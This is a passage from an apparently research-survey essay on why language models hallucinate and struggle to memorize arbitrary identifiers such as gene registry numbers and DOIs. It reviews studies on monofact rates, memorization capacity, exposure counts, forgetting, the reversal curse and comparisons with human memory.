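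That is only half as steep as the rise in the monofact rate, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration also rose. The bigram models may not have made errors for the reason the theorem gives, however. A bigram model predicts each item from only the one before it, so it can combine parts of different films even when it was trained on all of them. Miao and Kearns also found that the relationship varied with the type of model and data, so their results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

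They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less and learned faster when the rate was low. But all the training sets were the same size, so a set with fewer monofacts also repeated its other facts more often. The improvement may have come partly from this extra repetition.

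Miao and Kearns also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating some training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They trained T5-small on a set with a monofact rate of 27.65%, normally for the first two thirds of training and then with 5% of the examples included ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

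This didn't help the model recall more facts. When Miao and Kearns prompted it for a specific detail, such as someone's birthday, its accuracy stayed about where it was before the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. The model seems to have more often produced facts to which it assigned high probability, which helps when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open but not when a user asks about a particular person.

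In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating them at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models.

### New statements, true and false

The T5-small result suggests that a model might avoid hallucination by giving up calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that this works only if the model also stops producing new statements. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that true ones are rare. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating.

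The result depends on an unusual definition of a fact as any statement that the source of the training data could contain. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that never appears there counts as a hallucination.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also suits science poorly, because some untested ideas are much more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one discovery per false statement. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA sequence changes with specified effects. Models made more discoveries when their training data had a higher monofact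 rate.

Guessing can be useful when the facts have some structure. But with arbitrary identifiers, a model would on average guess one birthday correctly for every 364 it got wrong, and one gene number correctly for every 44,399 it got wrong.

### Facts that the model has seen

In the theorem, the training data either contains a fact or doesn't, and the upper limit comes from a method that remembers everything it has seen. Real models do much worse than that method. Llama 3.1 8B learned almost none of the gene numbers after seeing each one 100 times, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B missed most Human Phenotype Ontology codes, even for terms that people had used to annotate diseases.

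The theorem can explain some failures to recall a link in reverse. It counts questions rather than facts, so "What is the number of ULK1?" and "Which gene is HGNC:12558?" count separately, and the training text may have answered only one of them. The theorem can't explain why a model fails to retrieve an answer it has stored.

The gap is clearest for academic references. Authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and catalogues and other papers also mention them, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that models have no statistical reason to invent references. But models often do, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the network remembers some titles and not others.

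Limited storage is one possible reason. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model's parameters have to hold many kinds of information besides article titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops this into a separate theory, in which a model with too little memory accepts some false statements even after seeing every fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) connects the two explanations through rare facts, which indicate how much the training data has left out and also add to what the model has to memorize one by one.

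## What does it take for a model to store an arbitrary fact?

To store an arbitrary fact, a model needs enough room in its parameters, and the fact must appear often enough in training. A registry the size of the human gene catalogue is small enough that room isn't the limiting factor.

### Where a model keeps facts

Large language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. An attention layer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. A widely held view is that the feed-forward layers store facts and attention gathers the context needed to recall them.

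A feed-forward layer can work as a key-value memory. Each unit has one set of weights that makes it respond to a certain pattern (the key) and another that determines what it adds to the prediction when it does (the value). If a user asks for the registry number of TP53, attention has to combine "TP53" with "registry number" at the end of the question. Units that respond to this combination can then make the tokens of 11998 more probable.

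In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested this account in small models with one attention layer and one feed-forward block. They trained the models on a set of random sequences of zeros and ones, then on an entirely new set, which made the models forget the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the models again predicted the first set better than chance. The feed-forward weights must have held at least part of the old memories.

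The attention layer had a different role. A simple classifier using its output was over 80% accurate from early in training at identifying which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing. The classifier was right less than half the time when it used the feed-forward output instead.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

Researchers measure capacity by training a model on random data, which it can't predict from any pattern, and calculating how many bits it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used a table that assigned a random number to each pair of numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of 64 tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues used random sequences of 100 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information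 Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, used random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France".

| Study | Bits per parameter | What counted as stored |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | about 2 | Information about the biographies, after 1,000 exposures |
| Zhong and Andreas | 2.9 | Table entries the model got right |
| Morris and colleagues | about 3.6 | Any reduction in uncertainty |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | Sequences predicted with at least 90% accuracy |
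| Basareh and colleagues | 2.0 to 2.2, for larger sets | Sets in which the model got every fact right |

The figures differ partly because the researchers count differently. If training raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 2, Morris and colleagues count 10 bits, although the model may still output another token half the time. Nguyen and colleagues count nothing for a sequence until the model predicts 90% of it.

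How much a model stores also depends on the amount of training. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Nguyen and colleagues made some sequences far more common than others. In their longest runs, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 42 times, so the models spent much of their training on sequences they already knew.

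Numerical precision matters less. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Most of these measurements come from models far smaller than a chatbot, so applying them to models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

### Does a slightly wider model hold far more?

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported a result that suggests all these estimates are too low. They measured how wide a model has to be to memorize a given number of facts, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A single-layer model needed a width of about 3 to memorize 45 facts and 19 to memorize 49,920.

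This count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each subject in the experiment was its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. For the largest set, it contained 99% of the model's parameters. With the table included, capacity levelled off at slightly over 2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

The table must also have held most of the facts. The rest of that model had 4,617 parameters. At 32 bits each, they could hold at most 148,000 bits, but the facts took up 700,000. So a model can store facts outside its feed-forward layers.

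Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192. The model width needed to store them rose from 6 to 45, and about three quarters of the parameters were outside the embedding table. The model stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. Chatbots are closer to this case, because they build the names of genes and papers from common tokens instead of having a separate token for each.

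### Would a whole registry fit?

Picking one of 44,400 gene numbers takes 15.4 bits, so storing all of them takes about 690,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. The gene numbers would take up about 0.004% of that, or 0.017% at the lowest estimate of 0.5 bits per parameter.

The model that memorized 49,920 random facts is more direct evidence of this. It had only about 321,000 parameters, some 25,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, yet those facts contain slightly more information than all the gene numbers.

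A model needs more capacity to answer in both directions. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a company's registration code from its name and its name from the code. The models stored the two directions no more efficiently than two unrelated sets of facts. But even twice 690,000 bits is a tiny fraction of a large model's capacity.

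Models therefore don't lose gene numbers for lack of capacity. A fact that fits can still be hard to recall because other facts interfere with it, as in Smith and colleagues' signal-and-noise account.

The answer is different for DOIs, the registry numbers of academic papers. Suppose that there are 400 million of them. Picking one takes 28.6 bits, so the full register needs about 11.4 billion bits:

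| Capacity per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters | Share needed for 400 million DOIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 4 billion bits | 286% |
| 2 bits | 16 billion bits | 71% |
| 3.6 bits | 28.8 billion bits | 40% |

DOIs have some structure, which reduces the total. But the model also needs room for the papers' titles, language and everything else it knows. A model of this size could not reasonably hold the whole register.

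Lu and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata's 15 billion facts, with 100 exposures to each. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 0.5 billion parameters.

### How many exposures does a fact need?

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Each exposure was a short passage, such as an advertisement or a forum reply, that stated or implied the fact. The models then answered four-choice questions. In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%, climbing quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelling off near 1,000.

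Choosing among four answers takes only 2 bits, so a model may need more exposures to produce a five-digit code without options to choose from. The training passage also has to share tokens with the question. Gaber and colleagues found that, for a model trained on English and Arabic, a passage in the other language was worth only about 1% as much as a passage in the language of the question. When they replaced Arabic with a copy of English in which every token had a different number, exposure in one copy gave no measurable help with questions in the other.

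Lu and colleagues found a similar plateau when they required models to give the exact answer. They used a table of facts about real companies, including founding dates, legal representatives and credit numbers, which are registration codes. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew in proportion to the model's size. For a fixed size, it followed this formula:

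capacity = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

C* is the most the model can hold, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Each further pass adds less than the one before, and capacity levelled off near 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing accurately. A gene number that appears in a handful of articles is far below that threshold.

Later training can also overwrite a fact. Lu and colleagues trained a model only on credit numbers, and it recalled 30.7% of them. After they trained it further on the names of legal representatives, it recalled none of the numbers. So a code that appears only early in training may be forgotten by the end.

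How much a model forgets depends on the form of the later training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some runs repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and others used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the runs with fixed formats and 46% in the runs with varied examples.

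Varied examples might seem to make a fact more durable, but a further experiment pointed to a different explanation. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact in either style, followed by ten others in either style. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that it answered correctly:

| First fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
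| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The style of the first fact made no clear difference. Repeating the later facts in fixed formats caused the forgetting, although traces of a fact often remained in the model's probabilities after it could no longer answer. The test also included questions that require reasoning from a fact, and there is no obvious equivalent for a registry number.

### Models get better at memorizing

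The number of exposures a model needs to store an arbitrary fact varies. Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and trained models to predict each bit from the ones before it. The kth most common sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, as in Zipf's law. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model correctly predicted 90% of its bits. A model usually can't predict every bit, because it needs roughly the first 17 to identify which of the 100,000 sequences it is reading.

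Larger models memorized sequences after fewer exposures. Within each model, rare sequences also needed fewer exposures than common ones. In the 12-layer models, the number needed was proportional to k^−0.7, where k is the sequence's frequency rank, so a sequence at rank 1,000 needed about one twenty-fifth as many exposures as one at rank 10.

Rarity itself can't make a random sequence easier to learn, but a model reaches the memorization threshold for rare sequences later in training than for common ones. By then it has trained on the common ones and stores more at each exposure, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorization.

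The same numbers show how fast the models improved:

1. The time it takes to memorize a sequence is the number of exposures it needs divided by its frequency. That is proportional to k^−0.7 ÷ k^−1, or k^0.3.
2. Let R(t) be the number of bits the model would have stored by time t if it had seen the same sequence at every step. A sequence with frequency p reaches 100 bits when p × R(t) = 100. Since p is proportional to 1/k, R(t) at that moment is proportional to k.
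3. Combining the two, R(t) is proportional to t^(1/0.3), or about t^3.3. The amount stored per exposure is the slope of R(t), which is proportional to about t^2.3.

Doubling the training time multiplies the amount stored per exposure by about five. The improvement eventually stops, and it stops sooner in smaller models.

To test the effect directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, because the old sequences don't help predict the new ones, but it recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

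The researchers think that the attention layer learns a general way to summarize any sequence, so only the stored memories have to change. Larger models can pass on a more detailed summary, which would explain why they learn faster. A simplified mathematical model of this process also learned a second set of sequences faster than the first. It is more an illustration than a test, though, because its memory is designed to store every sequence it receives.

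*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same improvement in models that had already learned ordinary language. Pythia-1B, with 1 billion parameters, needed 29 passes to memorize a string of 1,024 random letters. After memorizing 15 other strings, it needed only eight. It forgot earlier strings as it learned new ones, but the forgetting slowed as it memorized more of them.

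Pythia learned a string of 1,024 random letters, which contains about 4,800 bits, in 29 exposures. Pericharla and colleagues tried to teach 600 gene numbers, which contain roughly twice as many bits, to the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. It learned 1.2% of them in 100 exposures, so arbitrary content alone can't explain why it failed to learn the rest.

The training method may explain part of the difference, since Pericharla and colleagues trained only a small set of extra parameters. The cues also differed. In a long random string, the letters just before a given point usually identify that point, but the questions about gene numbers were nearly identical except for the gene's name. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

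### Why models sometimes memorize odd text best

Models sometimes memorize strange text better than ordinary text, which is surprising if arbitrary codes are hard to learn. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could memorize. It generally memorized passages with the rarest words best. Of the 20 it memorized most, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage from its first token alone.

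Speicher and colleagues found something similar when they varied the entropy of random strings, the average number of bits needed to specify each letter. A string that uses 26 letters equally often has 4.7 bits per letter, and one that uses only two has 1 bit. The models memorized the strings drawn from 26 letters first, although these contain nearly five times as much information. Pythia-1B had still not memorized the strings drawn from two letters after 100 passes.

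Strings with more varied letters may be easier to memorize because they contain better cues. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 17,576 three-letter combinations, so three letters are usually enough to identify a place in a string of 1,024. With a two-letter alphabet, it takes about 14 letters. But when Speicher and colleagues made short stretches more informative in another way, the strings became no easier to memorize, so better cues can't be the whole explanation.

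The "entropy-memorization law" seems to imply the opposite. Huang and colleagues (not the *CitePretrain* group) proposed it in 2025 after finding that models reproduced high-entropy text less accurately. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of research on what makes data hard to memorize.

These results can all be true because the researchers treat guessing differently. Huang and colleagues compare a model's output with the original, so predictable text scores well even if the model guesses some of it. Morris and colleagues subtract whatever a reference model could have predicted, which leaves little to count in an ordinary English sentence but a lot in a Japanese one.

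Speicher and colleagues observed both patterns at different stages of the same experiment. During the first few passes, most of their models learned only which letters a string contained and guessed among them. Guessing is right half the time with two letters and 4% of the time with 26, so the models were at first more accurate on the low-entropy strings. Later, when they began to memorize the order of the letters, they became more accurate on the high-entropy strings. Models probably never get past the first stage for most rare facts in ordinary training text.

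A gene number also lacks the features that make some odd text memorable. The Japanese passage began with a token that was very rare in the training data, so the model had seen few other continuations of it. HGNC:11998 consists of common digits in a format shared by tens of thousands of other numbers.

### One token at a time

A model that has stored most of a code may still get it wrong, because every token has to be right. At 90% accuracy per token, it gets a five-token code right 59% of the time and a 20-token DOI only 12% of the time. To get the DOI right 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% accuracy per token.

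Suppose a model has stored 90% of the information in each gene number. It lacks 1.54 of each number's 15.4 bits, so it gives the right number a probability of 2^−1.54, or about 34%. By Morris and colleagues' measure, this model has memorized nearly the whole registry, but it would get about two-thirds of the numbers wrong.

Tests of memorization can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, gave the model the correct earlier bits before each prediction, whereas a model answering a question has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Speicher and colleagues also found that models memorize the tokens of a string in no particular order. A model may therefore memorize the end of a code before the beginning, which is of little use when it has to write the beginning first.

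Choosing one token at a time can even miss the number to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the correct number for a gene is 11998, and the model gives it a probability of 40% and divides the other 60% equally among 30 numbers that begin with 12. The correct number is 20 times as likely as any other. But if the first token covers two digits, "12" has a probability of 60% and "11" only 40%. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "12", and the completed number will be that of a different gene.

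## How far do models' memory failures resemble people's?

Human memory experiments usually have a study phase and a test phase. Researchers can give a language model the study material in the same prompt as the questions, which tests reading from context, or train the model on it, which tests recall from weights. Most comparisons between people and models use the prompt, so they provide little evidence about why a model forgets a gene's registry number.

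### Interference within a prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 several classic memory tests. One was based on Anderson's fan experiment, in which people judged sentences more slowly when they had learned more facts about the person or place mentioned. The researchers gave the model 32 sentences of the form "The doctor is in the park" and then asked it whether test sentences were old or new. The new sentences recombined people and places from the list. The model was 99.1% accurate when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

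A larger version used made-up identifiers for objects and locations, and each identifier appeared in 1 to 20 facts. In each of five runs, the model read 980 pairs and then judged those pairs and 980 false ones.

| | Items in 1 fact | Items in 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs judged old | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs judged old | 16.9% | 52.5% |

The model kept recognizing what it had read, but it accepted many more false combinations. The figure for 20 facts per item is doubtful because the study list at that level contained all 400 possible pairs of its 20 objects and 20 locations. Either the false pairs included other items, or some were on the list and "old" was the correct answer. This problem can't explain the whole rise in false acceptances, which began at three facts per item, when many combinations were still unused.

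People show a similar pattern in some experiments. Reder and Ross found in 1983 that false recognition rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts increased from one to four, but correct recognition did not consistently fall. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, false recognition rose from 3% to 7%, but correct recognition also fell, from 98% to 90%.

In Anderson's theory, each additional fact weakens the links to the others, so the evidence for studied pairs should decline as facts are added. Cao and colleagues measured this evidence as log(P(old)/P(new)), where P is the probability the model gave each answer. The average rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs and from −4.7 to about 0 for false pairs. These results better fit global matching, a different family of psychological theories in which a test item seems familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything studied.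 A false pair therefore seems more familiar when its parts have appeared often.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, also found interference mainly for absent items. They gave two open models from 2023, Mistral and SOLAR, a list of 26 person-place facts and measured the probabilities of the answers "present" and "absent". Both models were less confident that a pair was absent when the person appeared in more facts. When the place appeared in more facts, Mistral's confidence fell less sharply and SOLAR's rose. Neither model showed a reliable effect for pairs that were on the list.

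In another test, the list contained half the members of a category, such as birds. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that a typical bird was absent from the list than that an unusual one was. A model learns during training which birds are typical, so its weights affected how it processed the prompt. But RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues also caution that the effects may be too weak to cause errors.

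In both studies, models had to accept or reject a pair, whereas a user who asks for a gene's registry number needs the model to produce one. Some errors in recall from weights look like false recombinations, such as the references GPT-4.1 made by joining pieces of real papers, but it is unknown whether these errors have the same cause as those in the studies.

### False memories and nonsense strings

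People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 recognized every studied word but also accepted 11.4% of these lures, compared with 5.3% of other new words. They consider this consistent with human behavior, but the effect is much weaker than in people. In the 1995 experiments by Roediger and McDermott that supplied the lists, people accepted the lures about as often as the words they had studied. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected every lure. The lists are well known, so the models may have encountered them in training.

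Models recognize meaningless material in a prompt almost as well as meaningful material, whereas people usually remember words much better than nonwords. When Cao and colleagues replaced the people and locations with random strings, so that "library" became "s3mc01m", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.8%. Its performance still changed in the same direction as people's does, with slightly fewer correct recognitions and slightly more false ones.

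A model can copy arbitrary strings from its prompt because copying doesn't require understanding. Suppose a prompt contains "The doctor is in s3mc01m" and later "The doctor is in". Some of the model's attention components, called induction heads, match the repeated words to their earlier occurrence and copy what came next. This works the same way for "s3mc01m" as for "library", although the nonsense string may take more tokens.

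A model recalling from its weights has no earlier passage to match. It can therefore copy a long code perfectly from a document but be unable to produce it in a new conversation.

### Learning from one to three exposures

An early study of recall from weights found more human-like results. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on sets of 600 sentences from recent blog posts. Each model saw each sentence one, two or three times. Orhan also used sentences with scrambled letters and sequences of 25 random words from *Moby Dick*.

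In the recognition test, a model succeeded if it found the studied item more predictable than a new one. Almost all the models scored very highly after a single exposure, even when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one. In the recall test, the model received the first half of an item and had to complete it, which was much harder:

| Exposures | Ordinary sentences | Random words and scrambled letters |
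|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| 2 | Very good in the best models | Near chance |
| 3 | Nearly perfect in most models | Good in the best models |

As with people, recognition was easier than recall, and meaningful text was easier to recall than meaningless text. Forgetting also looked similar to people's. When Orhan continued training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on news articles, recall fell steeply over the first ten updates. Recall of the random material was at chance by then, while recall of ordinary sentences then declined more slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Even after the model could no longer recall the random word sequences, it still assigned them higher probability than new ones.

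Orhan's three exposures are far fewer than the hundreds that other studies found necessary, but Orhan chose training settings that maximized memory, tested the models immediately and gave them half of each item as a cue. A gene number mentioned three times during a long training run has none of these advantages. Orhan also estimates that the models recognized sentences better than the people in a 1967 experiment by Roger Shepard. That comparison is loose, because Orhan took the models' choices directly from their probabilities, whereas Shepard's volunteers had to decide which sentence seemed familiar.

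### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact during training or stored it but didn't recall it for that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. This text resembles what the model probably saw in training. In one version of the test, the model had to continue the text, and in the other, it had to answer a question added to the text. They collected eight responses to each version and counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable responses to either version were correct.

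They then asked four questions without showing the model the passage. Two followed the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly. They asked these questions with and without reasoning, but always tested storage without it, so that the model could not work out the answer step by step.

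By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Larger models mainly stored more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but the larger models still could not recall many of the additional facts they had stored.

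Rarity affected recall more than storage. This table compares facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts known with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled without it. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that didn't count as stored, so it seems mostly to help models retrieve facts already in their weights.

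The size of the gap between storage and recall depends on how Calderon and colleagues define them. They count a fact as stored if the model passes one of two tests when given a long, helpful passage, but as known only if it passes all four tests without such a passage. The passage may also help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more convincing because they applied the same criteria to both.

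These results also don't show that models have stored most registry numbers, because Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, whereas many gene numbers rarely appear in print. Researchers could adapt the method by giving a model a gene's database record up to the registry number and asking it to continue the text. If the model produced the right number there but not when asked for it directly, it would have stored the number but failed to retrieve it.

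### Reasoning and tip-of-the-tongue states

Calderon and colleagues compare these failures to tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people often find a missing name by thinking about related things. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested why reasoning helps a model answer simple factual questions. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on two sets of questions, from 20.6% to 26.2% and from 45.7% to 55.4%. Normal reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so on a single attempt most of the gain came from extra computation rather than from the content of the reasoning.

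The content mattered more when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts and checked whether any was correct. In that test, a short list of facts taken from the model's own reasoning recovered most of the benefit, even after the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer. For instance, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine. Gekhman and colleagues liken this to how one idea activates related ideas in human memory.

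The related facts can also be wrong. Reasoning that contained only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time on one set of questions and 71.1% on the other. When the reasoning contained at least one false fact, those rates fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

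Models' memory failures only partly resemble tip-of-the-tongue states. In both cases, information that seems to be missing can surface later without new learning. But a person in this state feels sure of knowing the word, and Calderon and colleagues did not test whether models can tell which of their failures are temporary. Repeating "Let me think" a few hundred times can also help models, but it doesn't obviously help people. And listing facts about a gene does little to narrow down its registry number, so reasoning may help less with recalling arbitrary identifiers than with recalling the names of kings.

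### The reversal curse

A model may learn a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. They wrote some facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others with the description first, then asked about the facts in both directions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
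|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on facts that put the name before the description, the model was prompted with the description and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better. But when the researchers put the statement in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size could reverse it almost perfectly. The reversal curse therefore affects how models recall facts from their weights but not how they use facts in the prompt.

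Real facts showed a similar imbalance. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it had identified, it could name the parent's child 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't see how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse comes from how models are trained. When a model trains on "A is B", the update makes B more probable after A, but it need not make A more probable after B. Later research supports this. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models failed because of word order, not because they misunderstood inverse relations, and that training on both orders largely removed the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists in models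 trained on huge amounts of text because, under Zipf's law, many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. They reduced it by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a different change to the training data lets even a one-layer transformer learn the reverse direction.

Some researchers object to describing the reversal curse as a failure of logic. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" doesn't mean the same as its reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) accordingly defines the curse in terms of a relation and its inverse, not as swapping the two ends of a sentence. The objection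 barely applies to registry numbers, because each number belongs to exactly one gene. So the curse is a plausible reason why GPT-4o was even worse at finding a gene from its number than a number from its gene.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the reverse link but have trouble recalling it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse, but in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. However, a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can use the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, so it may not need the reverse link.

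The same shortcut may explain why reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2. A model that reasons can list likely bands and check each one in the forward direction, which would be impractical with 44,400 genes.

People are much less one-sided than language models when recalling pairs. Caplan et al. (2006) call it striking that people recall learned pairs about equally well in either direction. Someone who can recall B from A can usually also recall A from B. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, found that people could reverse pairs even after training in only one direction, with a one-second delay between the two items. The symmetry may not be complete. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that the two directions can change separately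 when the items are related in meaning.

Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the reversal curse in their models. They note that people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but the alphabet is a long sequence rather than a pair of items. The reversal curse is therefore one of the clearest differences between human and model memory.

### Do the explanations for forgotten names apply to models?

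The Baker/baker effect has several proposed explanations, and some of them have a rough counterpart in language models.

| Explanation in people | Closest counterpart in models |
|---|---|
| Names have few links to other knowledge | Related text helps a model learn a meaningful fact but not a code |
| Only one connection leads to a name | A model may learn a link in only one direction |
| Many unfamiliar names are plausible | Recall gets worse as the number of possible codes grows |
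| People seldom use most names | Codes appear rarely in training text |
| The sounds of a name get too little activation, or a similar name blocks it | None that is obvious |
| A more interesting fact takes the learner's attention | None that is obvious |

Human and model memory failures are most alike in how a lack of links to other knowledge makes arbitrary identifiers hard to remember. This is the best supported explanation for people, and models also learn facts more easily when they fit a pattern. The processes may still differ, because people can use related knowledge as a cue, whereas a model may do better because the pattern leaves less information to store.

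The resemblance is weaker for forgetting through disuse. People may lose access to a name they haven't used for years, but a model's parameters don't change while nobody uses it. A model forgets when further training overwrites what it learned earlier, as in Orhan's experiment.

Codes that begin with the same tokens can compete while a text model writes its answer, though the model has no sounds to confuse. This only loosely resembles what happens in people, because a similar-sounding word tends to help them remember. Researchers could look for a similar effect in models by showing a model a similar code before the question and checking whether it helps or misleads the model.

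### Similar behavior, different mechanisms

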